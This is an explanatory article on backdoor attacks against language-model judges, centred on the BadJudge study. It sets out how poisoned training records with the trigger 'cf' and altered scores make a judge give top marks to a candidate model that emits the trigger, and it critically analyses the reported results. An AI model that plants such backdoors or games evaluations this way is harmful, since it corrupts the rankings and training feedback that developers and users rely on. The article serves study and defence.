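# Backdoor attacks on language-model judges: how a planted trigger token raises an attacker's scores

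## What a language-model judge is and what a backdoor is

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and to produce feedback for training new models. Anyone who can change some of a judge's training data may be able to change its verdicts. One way to do this is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. A judge with a backdoor marks ordinary answers normally but gives top marks to any answer that contains the trigger, however poor the answer is. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted such backdoors in judges and measured how much the attacker's scores rose.

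Language-model judges became common because human markers are slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures are crude. Those measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compare an answer with a reference text, and Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, point out that they often fail to recognise a good answer that differs from the reference. A strong language model does better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared models' verdicts with those of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. The strongest models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another. A survey from April 2026, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, lists benchmarks, reinforcement learning and AI-assisted review among the current uses.

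### Point-wise and pairwise judging

The candidate is the model whose answers the judge reads. Al Masoud and colleagues sort judges by how many answers they read at once. A point-wise judge reads one answer and gives it a score, here a whole number from 1 to 5. A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some judges rank longer lists of answers.

Arena-Hard is a typical pairwise test. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it as a set of 500 difficult user questions. For each question, GPT-4 compares the candidate's answer with a fixed baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4.

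Point-wise judging is more convenient than pairwise judging because it doesn't need a second answer, but it is harder because the judge has nothing to compare the answer with. In pairwise judging, the order of the two answers can affect the judge's decision.

A point-wise judge can compare two answers if someone scores each one separately and picks the higher score. Reward models, whose scores are used to train other models, compare answers this way. Kim, Suk and colleagues tested this method against direct pairwise judging, using one version of GPT-4 on Auto-J Eval, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with people on 83.1% of pairs when asked directly which answer was better, but on 54.3% when the researchers compared its separate scores. Part of that gap may arise because two answers can easily tie on a five-point scale, and the judge gets credit only if the answer people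 preferred has a strictly higher score.

### Prompted judges and fine-tuned judges

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt and no changes to its weights, the numbers set by training. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges, includes two judges of this type. One is prompted simply to choose between two answers. The other is prompted to write its own answer first, then analyse the two competing ones before giving a verdict.

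A fine-tuned judge is a language model with further training on examples of judging. *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and the Prometheus models as examples.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, give several reasons to train a special judge even though GPT-4 can do the job. The inner workings of a commercial model are secret, and its owner can change it at any time, so another laboratory may be unable to reproduce a result. They also cite cost, estimating that using GPT-4 to evaluate four models in four sizes each on 1,000 test cases could cost over $2,000 at 2023 prices.

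Small open models judge badly without training for the task. Kim, Suk and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, by correlating its scores with GPT-4's on MT Bench, a set of 80 questions. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in trend and 0 none. The correlation was 0.284 with a prompt alone and 0.561 after training on point-wise examples. Untrained models also often failed to produce a score that a program could read, so the researchers had to rerun them until they did.

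Prompted and fine-tuned judges differ in which training data an attacker could target. A prompted judge depends on the data its developer used to train the general model. A fine-tuned judge also depends on a much smaller dataset made up entirely of verdicts.

### One record of a judge's training data

The Feedback Collection is one such dataset. Kim, Shin and colleagues built it and used it to fine-tune Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, into the first of the Prometheus models. Each record has four inputs and two outputs. The example below comes from the companion test set, which they built by the same procedure and in the same format.

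| Part of the record | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Instruction (input) | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it |
| Answer to judge (input) | A short account that speaks of a "biochemical reaction", chlorophyll and chloroplasts, and gives chemical formulas |
| Reference answer (input) | A model answer worth 5, which compares plants to little chefs who gather ingredients |
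| Rubric (input) | Can a non-expert understand the answer? A description follows for each score from 1 (full of jargon) to 5 (completely clear) |
| Written feedback (output) | The explanation is decent, but the technical terms and formulas could confuse a non-expert |
| Score (output) | 3 |

GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the Feedback Collection. The researchers drafted 50 rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 expanded them to 1,000. It then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, 20,000 in all. For every instruction, GPT-4 produced five answers with feedback, one for each score. The researchers gave GPT-4 the score first and asked for an answer that would deserve it. GPT-4 also wrote a second top-scoring answer to serve as the reference. The collection has 100,000 records, with 20,000 at each score so that the judge does not learn to favour one.

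In training, the model reads the four inputs and learns to generate the feedback and then the score, with a fixed marker between them. Only errors in the feedback and the score count towards the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. The model therefore learns which features of the instruction and the answer go with which verdict, rather than how to write either text. With clean data, those features include jargon or a missing step. On the photosynthesis answer, the trained Prometheus objected to much the same terms as GPT-4 and also gave a 3. But the procedure doesn't restrict the model to features related to quality, so if a meaningless word regularly accompanies a score of 5, the model can learn that association too.

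The dataset for pairwise judges is a reworking of the same material. Kim, Suk and colleagues took the five answers to each instruction and formed every possible pair, ten per instruction, which gives the 200,000 records of the Preference Collection. The old scores decide the new verdict: an answer with a 4 beats an answer with a 2. GPT-4 then wrote fresh feedback comparing the two. The rubric keeps its general question and drops the descriptions of the five scores. In symbols, with *i* for the instruction, *r* for an answer, *a* for the reference answer, *e* for the rubric, *v* for the feedback and *s* for the verdict, the two kinds of judge are these functions:

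- point-wise: (*i*, *r*, *a*, *e*) → (*v*, *s*), where *s* is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5;
- pairwise: (*i*, *r*₁, *r*₂, *a*, *e*) → (*v*, *s*), where *s* names the first or the second answer.

Each answer in the Feedback Collection appears in four pairs of the Preference Collection, so an attacker who altered an answer and its score before the pairing would also have altered four pairwise records. Tong and colleagues trained their main point-wise judge on the Feedback Collection and their pairwise judge on the Preference Collection.

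### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

The basic terms are easiest to see in a simpler task. Suppose a company trains a classifier on 10,000 tweets labelled "hate speech" or "no hate speech". An attacker wants the classifier to label hateful tweets "no hate speech", which is called the target label. The attacker picks "cf", a string that hardly ever occurs in normal English, as the trigger, and then alters 100 of the training tweets. The poisoning rate is the share of training records altered, here 1%.

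The attacker can alter them in two ways. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker inserts "cf" into hateful tweets and changes their labels to "no hate speech". Since "cf" is the one thing these relabeled tweets have in common, the classifier learns that "cf" overrides the rest of the tweet. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker inserts "cf" into harmless tweets and leaves their labels alone. Once the company starts using the classifier, the attacker adds "cf" to a hateful tweet and, if the poisoning has succeeded, the classifier lets it through.

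For a point-wise judge, the target label is a score of 5. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker inserts the trigger into a weak answer and raises its score from 2 to 5. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker would look for answers that already have a 5, which make up one in five records in the Feedback Collection.

Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot than poisoning with false labels, where a hateful tweet labelled harmless looks wrong to anyone who reads it. It is also harder to carry out, because the content of the record already fits the target label (*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, 2025). The classifier can label these tweets correctly from their content, so it relies less on the trigger. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which studies images, clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate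 and still succeed less often.

Careful optimisation can reduce this handicap. *Narcissus* (2022) reports a highly effective clean-label attack on image classifiers that used carefully optimised alterations to only 0.05% of the training set. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), a study of speech recognition, likewise states that a clean-label attack needs a calculated disturbance of the signal in addition to the trigger. An attacker who only adds a rare word to good answers makes no such optimised change, and should expect weaker results.

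### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Developers normally test a model on examples it did not see in training. Those examples come from ordinary sources and do not contain the trigger. The poisoned tweet classifier can label all of them correctly, because on tweets without "cf" it has learned the same task as a clean classifier. Adding more tweets without "cf" to the test set would not reveal what happens when "cf" appears. The tester would have to try the trigger, and only the attacker knows what it is. The trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure instead of a word.

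The usual checks on judges can also miss a backdoor. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people or of a stronger model. Kim, Suk and colleagues, for instance, used 320 answers to the MT Bench questions from four well-known models. None of those models had any connection with an attacker, so a backdoored judge could have scored their answers just as a clean one would. Tong and colleagues use a similar check to measure how well an attack stays hidden. They measure the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on answers without the trigger, which is called clean agreement here. A sharp fall in clean agreement after poisoning may well attract attention, but a small fall looks like normal variation between training runs.

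Reading the training data is a more direct check, but reviewers can read only a small part of a large dataset. For the Preference Collection, human annotators examined 200 of the 200,000 records and found that the feedback was consistent with the verdict in 99.5% of them. That is about one mismatch in 200 without any attack. If an attacker altered 1% of the records, a random sample of 200 would contain two altered records on average, and a reviewer could easily mistake them for ordinary errors.

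### Where the idea comes from

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, beginning with one that reads handwritten digits. In its scenario, a user pays an outside party to train a network and gets back one that does well on the user's own test images but misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) extended the attack to pre-trained language models, with keywords as triggers. The backdoor remained even after a user downloaded the poisoned weights and fine-tuned them for a new task, and the best version of the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time. Tong and colleagues extended the attack to judges. Their trigger is the rare word "cf", which a second model, the candidate, includes in its own answers.

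## How the attack links a poisoned judge to a candidate that emits the trigger

The attacker in the tweet example types the trigger "cf" into each hateful tweet. This doesn't work well against a judge, because the text a judge scores comes from another model, often in a test that somebody else runs. Tong and colleagues therefore have the attacker train both the candidate and the judge. The candidate learns to put the trigger in every answer, and the judge learns to give the top score to any answer that contains it.

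The attacker gains little from a poisoned judge or a trigger-emitting candidate alone. The poisoned judge has no effect on scores until a candidate emits the trigger, "cf" at the start of an answer, which a clean judge would treat as a stray string.

### Training the candidate

The attacker owns the candidate and all of its training data, so the poisoning rate doesn't need to be low. Tong and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama-3-8B on 100,000 conversations from UltraChat-200k, a public set of chatbot dialogues, and put the trigger in every conversation. They gave the trained model the 80 MT Bench questions and checked by hand that every answer contained the trigger.

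This candidate has no backdoor in the sense used so far, because it emits "cf" whatever the input is. Every answer in its training data contained the trigger, so it had no condition to learn. The paper is slightly inconsistent about where the trigger was added. The pseudocode adds it only to the answers, while a formula in the appendix also puts it in front of the prompts. The attack only needs the trigger to be in every training answer, which is true in both versions.

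The candidate should also put the trigger in the same position as in the judge's training data. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested the effect of position on a small model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using the trigger phrase "tell me seriously". When the phrase was at the start of the review in both training and testing, the model called 93.2% of negative reviews positive. When the phrase was at the start in training but at random positions in testing, the figure fell to 44.0%. With only the word "seriously" at the start, it was 23.6%. Tong and colleagues put "cf" at the start of the answer for both models, and the candidate has to reproduce only that short string.

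### One answer, from question to score

Suppose a tester asks the poisoned candidate to explain photosynthesis to a middle school student. The candidate writes "cf", followed by the jargon-filled explanation that received a 3 in the earlier example. The tester gives the poisoned judge this answer, along with the question, the reference answer and the rubric.

The judge writes its feedback before its score, and may object to the jargon just as a clean judge would. If the attack works, the learned association with "cf" outweighs that feedback and the judge gives a score of 5. In the notation used earlier, with *t* for the trigger, a clean judge maps (*i*, *r*, *a*, *e*) to (*v*, 3) and the poisoned judge maps (*i*, *t* + *r*, *a*, *e*) to (*v*, 5).

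The attacker does nothing while the test runs. The tester may be honest and may have chosen questions the attacker has never seen. Because the candidate adds "cf" to all its answers, the judge can use the trigger to identify the attacker's model. The judge receives no other information about who wrote an answer, so any other model that happened to begin its answers with "cf" could benefit too.

### A poisoned record

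Tong and colleagues reproduce one of the records they used to poison the judge. In the instruction, a school principal asks what to do about two of the school's best teachers, who are arguing in public about how to teach advanced mathematics. The rubric is for scoring how well the answer handles conflict.

The answer begins with "cf", then advises the principal to speak privately with both teachers, suggest a blend of their methods and remind them of their shared goal. This advice is sensible but thin, and the reference answer goes further by proposing a meeting where each teacher explains their approach and a one-term trial of the combined method.

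The feedback is fair. It describes the answer as understanding and sensitive, but says the answer "lacks the depth of a score 5 response" because it gives no detailed plan and does not consider an open dialogue between the teachers. The next sentence still gives an overall score of 5, and the 5 is repeated after the marker that separates feedback from score.

The original score was almost certainly 4, because the feedback closely follows the rubric's description of a 4: handling the conflict effectively, showing understanding and sensitivity, and helping to calm the situation. If so, the attacker made three small changes to the record: adding "cf" to the start of the answer and replacing the digit in each of the two places where the score appears. The attacker kept the feedback GPT-4 wrote for the unaltered answer.

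Training rewards the judge for reproducing both the feedback and the score. Nearly all of the feedback here is honest, so the judge still learns to write reasonable criticism, even of answers with the trigger. The false part begins at the first changed digit, which comes after the whole critique. A 5 is an unlikely end to such a critique, but "cf" makes it predictable. The second digit is easy to predict because the model can copy the first.

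So the judge can learn to give a score that follows from the feedback unless the answer starts with "cf". Similarly, in the pairwise example, answer A carries the trigger and the verdict is A, even though the feedback favors answer B. Defenders can also look for such mismatches between the feedback and the result, though this had limited success in the paper's tests.

### The training objective

The training loss here is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the output in the training record. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write the usual objective as a plain average over all *n* records:

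θ* = arg min (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*x*, *y*, θ)

θ stands for the weights, *x* for an input, *y* for its label and *L* for the loss. "Arg min" means the weights that make the expression smallest. If someone poisons 10% of the records, those records make up 10% of the terms in this average.

The objective in *BadJudge* has two averages:

Θ̃ = arg min [ (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*; Θ), *y*) + (1/*M*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x̃*; Θ), *ỹ*) ]

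The first sum runs over the clean records and the second over the *M* poisoned ones. *N* is read here as the number of clean records. The term *f*(*x*; Θ) is the model's output for the input *x*. A tilde marks something the attacker has altered, so *x̃* is an input with the trigger, *ỹ* is the output the attacker wants and Θ̃ is the resulting set of weights. The attacker wants the model to do well on clean data and to output *ỹ* whenever the trigger is present.

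Taken literally, this gives the poisoned records much more weight than ordinary training would. With 90,000 clean records and 10,000 poisoned ones, each group supplies half of the objective, so one poisoned record counts as much as nine clean ones. With 99,000 clean records and 1,000 poisoned ones, one poisoned record would count as much as 99 clean ones. Lowering the poisoning rate would therefore not reduce the poisoned group's total weight.

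The experiments probably did not work this way. According to the paper, the attacker mixes the poisoned records back into the rest of the dataset, and the listed settings are for standard supervised fine-tuning, with one pass through the data in batches of 16. If 10% of the records are poisoned, a batch would contain 1.6 of them on average, and at 1%, about one batch in six would contain any. An attacker who only contributes data could not apply the extra weight anyway, because the developer runs the training. The formula is better read as a loose statement of the attacker's two aims than as a description of the training run.

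### Three levels of access

The attacker's control over the judge's training data depends on who the attacker is. Tong and colleagues distinguish three things an attacker might be able to choose: what the inputs contain, what labels they receive, and which records to poison.

In web poisoning, the attacker controls only the text they publish online. They cannot decide which pages a developer collects or how anyone scores them, but they can still guess that a very good answer will get a high score. To imitate this, the researchers drew a random subset of the Feedback Collection and added the trigger to the answers that already had a score of 5. They did not change any scores, so this is clean-label poisoning.

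A malicious annotator helps build the dataset, for instance by writing prompts for two models and rating their answers. This person chooses inputs and labels, but not which records the developer uses. For this case, the researchers again drew a random subset, added the trigger to every answer in it, and set every score to 5.

In weight poisoning, the attacker makes all three choices, then publishes the finished judge for others to download. Despite the name, the researchers poisoned the training data as before rather than editing the weights directly. This time, they took only records with a score below 5 and raised each score to 5.

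The counts below are rough estimates, based on the paper's description, of how many records each attack alters. The Feedback Collection's 100,000 records are spread evenly over the five scores, so a random 10% should contain about 2,000 at each score.

| Access level | What the attacker chooses | Answers given the trigger | Scores changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | Inputs | about 2,000 | 0 |
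| Malicious annotator | Inputs and labels | 10,000 | about 8,000 |
| Weight poisoning | Inputs, labels and choice of records | 10,000 | 10,000 |

By this count, the web-poisoning attack puts the trigger in about 2% of the training data, although its nominal rate is 10%. The malicious annotator plants five times as many triggers and also assigns false scores, so if the annotator's attack works better, the false scores may be only part of the reason. The annotator is easier to compare with weight poisoning because both put the trigger in 10,000 answers, though about 2,000 of the annotator's triggers go into answers that deserved a 5 anyway.

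### Why changed scores teach the judge more

At all three levels, every training answer that contains "cf" has a score of 5. The levels differ in how much the judge needs the trigger to predict the score.

If a response containing the trigger deserves its 5, the judge can learn to predict that score largely without the trigger. Clean-label poisoning usually has this weakness. Turner and colleagues measured it on images by restricting a standard backdoor attack to correctly labelled pictures. Even with 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class of image.

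When a poor answer is labeled 5, its content supports a lower score, so the trigger is the only feature that accounts for the 5. Tong and colleagues give this as their reason for changing only scores below 5 in the weight-poisoning attack. According to *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022), the model also learns to rely heavily on the trigger because it has to distinguish the poisoned record from similar clean records with other labels. The Feedback Collection has many similar records, since the five answers to each instruction share a question, a rubric and a reference answer.

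Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, express the idea mathematically. They consider a very simple classifier that gives each word or phrase a weight and adds the weights up to decide whether a text is positive. Let *x_T* be the number of times the trigger appears in a text, *w_T* its weight and *z* the sum over the whole text. The classifier's probability for "positive" is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If the training label is "positive", the slope of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is:

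∂*L*/∂*w_T* = −*x_T* / (1 + e^*z*) = −*x_T* (1 − *p*)

Training moves the weight against the slope, so each record raises *w_T* by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. When the classifier rates a text as very negative, *p* is close to 0 and the weight moves almost as far as a single appearance of the trigger can move it. The weight hardly moves if the classifier already rates the text as positive, because *p* is then close to 1.

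Suppose, for illustration, that early in training the judge gives the score 5 a probability of 0.9 for answers that deserve it and 0.02 for all others. Each honest record would then raise the trigger's weight by 0.1 units, and each relabelled record would raise it by 0.98.

- Web poisoning: 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 units.
- Malicious annotator: 2,000 × 0.1 + 8,000 × 0.98 = 8,040 units.
- Weight poisoning: 10,000 × 0.98 = 9,800 units.

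The order matches the paper's reasoning, with weight poisoning giving the strongest push and web poisoning by far the weakest. The sizes are less reliable because a real judge is not a sum of word weights, and the pushes shrink as the judge learns the trigger. The calculation puts weight poisoning only about a fifth ahead of the malicious annotator, but the measured gap for "cf" is far wider.

Relabelled records also differ in how strongly they link the trigger to a 5. The answer about the two teachers probably deserved a 4, so a judge might already give 5 a fair probability, and it would learn less about the trigger from that record than from an answer that deserved a 1. An attacker with full access could use only the worst answers. Wan and colleagues similarly selected texts that repeated the trigger and that a model rated as strongly negative. Compared with random choice, selection raised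 the success rate from 37.7% to 70.7% on tasks about toxic language but lowered it from 83.8% to 69.2% on tasks about sentiment.

The advantage of false labels is clearer. With 100 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues made a model misclassify 92.8% of negative texts when the labels were false and 55.6% when they were correct. With 400 correctly labelled examples, the rate reached only 77.6%. Raghuram and colleagues likewise poisoned 5% of the positive reviews in their clean-label attacks, but only 0.2% to 0.5% of the negative reviews in their dirty-label attacks.

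Correctly labelled examples can still plant a strong backdoor. Raghuram and colleagues put the phrase at the end of the review and reached a success rate of 99.2% with just 181 correctly labelled examples. Their model only had to choose between "positive" and "negative", so the result may not carry over to a judge, which writes a paragraph of feedback and then chooses among five scores.

### Lowering a competitor's score

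The same method can lower a competitor's scores. The attacker trains the judge to give the lowest score, 1, to any answer that contains the trigger, and the candidate that emits the trigger is the competitor's model.

The attacker has to get the trigger into a model that someone else controls. Tong and colleagues imagine a competitor who wants to customise a model and downloads an adapter, a small set of additional weights, from the internet. The attacker has trained the adapter so that the model always emits the trigger. When the competitor submits the customised model for evaluation, the poisoned judge gives it a lower score.

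To save computing time, the researchers reused the candidate that always writes "cf" for this test and paired it with a different judge. For the malicious-annotator version of that judge, they set the scores in the random subset of 10,000 records to 1 instead of 5. About 2,000 of those records would already have had a 1, so about 8,000 scores again changed. Attack success rate now means the share of answers that receive a 1.

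This variant requires more of the attacker, who must compromise the judge and also persuade a competitor to install the adapter. The competitor would have a good chance of noticing, since every answer from the customised model would begin with "cf". Tong and colleagues consider it the less practical of the two attacks.

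## How far scores rise in the main experiment

In their main experiment, Tong and colleagues trained a poisoned judge at each of the three access levels and had it score answers from a candidate that always writes "cf". Web poisoning raised the candidate's mean score from 1.31 to 2.33 out of 5. The mean reached 2.96 with a malicious annotator and 4.90 with weight poisoning.

### The design

The judge is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a version of the open model Mistral-7B tuned to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned all of its weights on 100,000 records from the Feedback Collection, 10% of which they had poisoned. For the Llama-3-8B candidate they trained only an adapter, which takes less compute. Training took about five hours per model on four graphics cards.

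The candidate then answered the 80 MT Bench questions, and the judge scored each answer from 1 to 5. A clean judge also scored the answers for comparison. The researchers repeated the test for all 18 combinations of three triggers, three access levels and two goals (raising the attacker's own scores or lowering a competitor's). Six combinations use "cf" as the trigger, and the rest use a biblical writing style or an unusual sentence structure.

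### What the measures count

The mean score is the average over the 80 answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those answers that receive the score the attacker wants:

ASR = (number of answers with the target score) / 80

The target score is 5, or 1 in the competitor test. The ASR can be above zero even without an attack, because a clean judge also gives some answers a 5 or a 1. Only the change in ASR after poisoning measures the backdoor's effect.

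Clean agreement counts only exact matches between the judge's score and that of GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. If GPT-4o-mini gives a 1, a judge's score of 2 counts as a disagreement, just as a 5 does. The clean judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 34 of the 80 answers, or 42.5%, which is a low starting point for a measure of normal behaviour.

The paper's formula for clean agreement uses the judge's scores on answers with the trigger, but its text describes answers without it. The results are only consistent with the text. After weight poisoning, the judge gave a 5 to 75 of the 80 triggered answers, and its clean agreement with GPT-4o-mini was 45%, or 36 answers. If both figures came from the same scores, GPT-4o-mini must have given a 5 to at least 31 answers, which would put its mean score at 2.5 or higher, but its reported mean is 1.61.

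That mean is also useful as an outside check on quality. The attacker has not tampered with GPT-4o-mini, so its scores should go up only if the answers get better.

### The attacker's own scores

The table gives the results for the trigger "cf" when the attacker raises their own scores. The clean judge gave none of these answers a 5. The second-to-last column is the rise divided by the largest possible rise, which is 5 minus the starting mean.

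| Access level | Mean before | Mean after | Rise in points | Answers with a 5 after poisoning | Share of available rise | GPT-4o-mini's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.01 | 1 of 80 (1.25%) | 27% | 1.60 |
| Malicious annotator | 1.35 | 2.96 | 1.61 | 20 of 80 (25.0%) | 44% | 1.64 |
| Weight poisoning | 1.51 | 4.90 | 3.39 | 75 of 80 (93.8%) | 97% | 1.61 |

GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same mean score in all three rows, so better answers cannot explain why the poisoned judges' scores differ so much. After weight poisoning, the judge's mean score was more than three points above GPT-4o-mini's.

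An attack can raise the mean score substantially even when its ASR is low. With web poisoning, only one of the 80 answers received a 5, an ASR of 1.25%, but the answers gained 81 points in total. That one answer can account for at most four of those points, so most of the gain came from answers that moved up to a 2, 3 or 4.

The two measures together also show that the malicious annotator's extra gain over web poisoning came from 19 more answers receiving a 5. The remaining answers scored about the same in both settings, with a mean of about 2.28 for the annotator's 60 and about 2.29 for web poisoning's 79. With weight poisoning, even the five answers that did not receive a 5 averaged 3.4, more than twice the clean judge's mean.

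Tong and colleagues do not report the mean score that each poisoned judge gives to answers without the trigger. If poisoning raised the web-poisoned judge's scores for all answers, part of the 1.01-point rise would not come from "cf". The judge's clean agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose to 55.0%, which is some evidence against a large general rise, because GPT-4o-mini's own scores are low. A small general rise is still possible. The clean judge scored these answers slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini did, so slightly higher scores might make the two agree more often.

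The difference between access levels matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to win a ranking. A candidate with a mean score of 4.90 would beat almost any honest competitor, while one with a mean of 2.33 would still lose to a model that honestly earned 2.5.

### Points, percentages and ratios

In the abstract, Tong and colleagues describe the effect of web poisoning as a "20% score inflation". They appear to have divided the rise of 1.01 points by the maximum score of 5. The candidate's score rose by 77%, from 1.31 to 2.33, but a reader could easily take the abstract to mean that it rose by only 20%. Even as a share of the scale, the rise is about 25% rather than 20%, because scores run from 1 to 5 and so can differ by at most four points.

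With weight poisoning, the score after the attack was 3.2 times the score before it. Poisoning can't triple every candidate's score, though, because the ratio depends heavily on the starting score. The maximum score is 5, so the score of a candidate that starts at 1.51 can rise by a factor of at most 3.3, and that of one that starts at 4 by at most 1.25.

The share of the available rise is easier to compare between candidates:

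(4.90 − 1.51) / (5 − 1.51) ≈ 97%

If the attack worked equally well for a candidate with an honest mean of 4, it would raise the mean to about 4.97. That is only 1.24 times the honest mean, although it would close nearly all of the gap to a perfect score. The experiment used only a weak candidate, so it is unknown whether the attack would work as well for a good one. A good candidate may be the more realistic case, since a developer with a competitive model has more reason to want first place.

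### What "before" means

The paper gives two accounts of the "before" scores. According to the table's caption, neither the judge nor the candidate was poisoned, but according to the text, the candidate's answers already contained the trigger and only the judge changed between "before" and "after".

The experiment described in the text is better because the answers stay the same, so any change in their scores must come from the judge. If the caption is right, the researchers also changed the candidate, and its answers could account for some of the difference. The numbers do not show which description is correct. The discrepancy probably matters little for the weight-poisoning result, because a clean judge should not treat "cf" as a sign of quality, and GPT-4o-mini's mean score for the candidate was also low.

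### How precise the figures are

With 80 questions, each answer changes ASR by 1.25 percentage points. The reported 93.8% is 75 of 80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. The interval is about 17% to 35% for the malicious annotator's 20 of 80, and about 0.2% to 7% for web poisoning's 1 of 80. That last interval is too close to zero to show that web poisoning produces any top scores.

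These intervals account for the choice of questions, but not for how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the judge with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Tong and colleagues state that the main results are averages over three seeds, which would partly address this, but the published figures look like single runs.

If each percentage were an average over three runs of 80 answers, it would be a multiple of 1/240, and only about a third of those multiples are also multiples of 1/80. The main table has 54 percentages that could show the difference, which are the ASR before and after poisoning and the clean agreement after poisoning in each of 18 rows. All 54 are multiples of 1/80, apart from rounding. The training settings also include only one seed, 42. The researchers may have combined the three scores for each answer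 into one whole number before they calculated the percentages, but the paper does not describe this step, and the simpler explanation is that each row comes from one run.

The "before" scores give a rough idea of how much scores vary without new training. If the text's account is right, all six "cf" rows start with the same clean judge and the same candidate, so their starting means should be equal. They range from 1.31 to 1.55. Randomness in generating the answers or the scores could produce such differences. A rise of one point is about four times this range, so the web-poisoning result is unlikely to be noise of this kind. A change of 0.2 points would be much less convincing.

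### Lowering a competitor's scores

When the attacker wants to lower a competitor's scores, the ASR starts very high because the clean judge already gave a 1 to between 61% and 81% of the answers across the three triggers. Tong and colleagues relate the starting ASR to the even spread of scores in the Feedback Collection, but that spread would give a 1 to only about 20% of the answers. The clean judge gave far more 1s because it rated these particular answers as poor. The researchers recognise that the high starting point leaves less room for the ASR to rise.

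| Access level | Mean before | Mean after | Share of 1s before | Share of 1s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | 1.49 | 1.84 | 68.8% | 45.0% |
| Malicious annotator | 1.55 | 1.04 | 63.7% | 96.2% |
| Weight poisoning | 1.44 | 1.04 | 68.8% | 96.2% |

With a malicious annotator or weight poisoning, 77 of the 80 answers received a 1. The mean score fell by more than 90% of the amount possible, but this was only 0.51 and 0.40 points, respectively, because the competitor already scored near the minimum. An attacker gains little by lowering a competitor's mean score from 1.44 to 1.04. A test with a strong competitor would have shown whether "cf" can make the judge give a 1 to an answer that deserves a 4 or 5.

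The rows are also consistent with the judge having become harsher in general. Clean agreement fell to 33.8% for the annotator's judge and 38.8% for the weight-poisoned one. A judge that gave a 1 to nearly every answer, with or without "cf", would have a very high ASR in this test without having learned a backdoor. The mean score on untriggered answers would also help to distinguish a backdoor from general harshness.

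Web poisoning was meant to lower the competitor's scores but raised them. The mean rose by 0.35 points, and the share of 1s fell by almost 24 percentage points. The training data may explain this. Tong and colleagues do not describe a separate version of web poisoning that puts the trigger in answers with a 1. If they used answers with a 5 here too, the judge would have learned to connect "cf" with good answers, and we would expect scores to rise.

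GPT-4o-mini gave the candidate's answers a mean score of about 1.9 in these rows and about 1.6 in the rows where the attacker raises their own scores, although the researchers reused the same candidate. Within each group of three rows, the means differ by no more than 0.04, so something other than the judge's poisoning seems to have changed between the groups, perhaps the answers or the way GPT-4o-mini scored them. The paper does not explain the difference.

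### Whether more access means a stronger attack

Tong and colleagues conclude that the attack gets stronger as the attacker gains more access to the training data. With "cf" as the trigger, the number of the attacker's answers that scored a 5 rose from 1 to 20 to 75 across the three levels of access. The confidence intervals for the three levels do not overlap.

The order is less consistent elsewhere. In the competitor test, a malicious annotator and weight poisoning both produced 77 scores of 1, but the annotator's judge changed more from its starting point. With the biblical style as the trigger, the annotator did better than weight poisoning (85.0% versus 62.5%).

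The size of the gap for "cf" is also hard to explain. By the earlier estimate, the weight-poisoning attacker changed only about 25% more scores than the annotator (10,000 against about 8,000), but the ASR was 93.8% for the weight-poisoning attacker and 25.0% for the annotator. The number of false scores cannot fully explain this, because with full access about 1,000 relabelled records were enough to make the judge give a 5 to more than three-quarters of the answers.

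The annotator's other 2,000 records are not an obvious reason either, because their answers already deserved a 5, so training the judge on them does not conflict with the attack.

The gap could still be due to chance differences between training runs, especially if each figure comes from a single run. The two datasets may also have differed in a way the paper does not describe. For example, if the annotator's records kept the honest score at the end of the feedback and changed only the digit after the marker, the judge would have learned a contradictory pattern. This is only a guess, but anyone could check it in the researchers' released code.

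The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a malicious annotator could achieve. There is stronger evidence that web poisoning is less effective than the other two levels, since it was the weakest for "cf" in both tests. Even that comparison mixes the effect of false scores with the effect of more triggers. To separate them, researchers would have to give each attacker the same number of triggered records.

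### How normal the poisoned judge looks

Tong and colleagues write on their conference poster that clean accuracy, their term for clean agreement, "remains similar across all settings". This is roughly true for "cf" and the attacker's own scores. Clean agreement rose from 42.5% to 55.0% with web poisoning, to 46.2% with the annotator and to 45.0% with weight poisoning.

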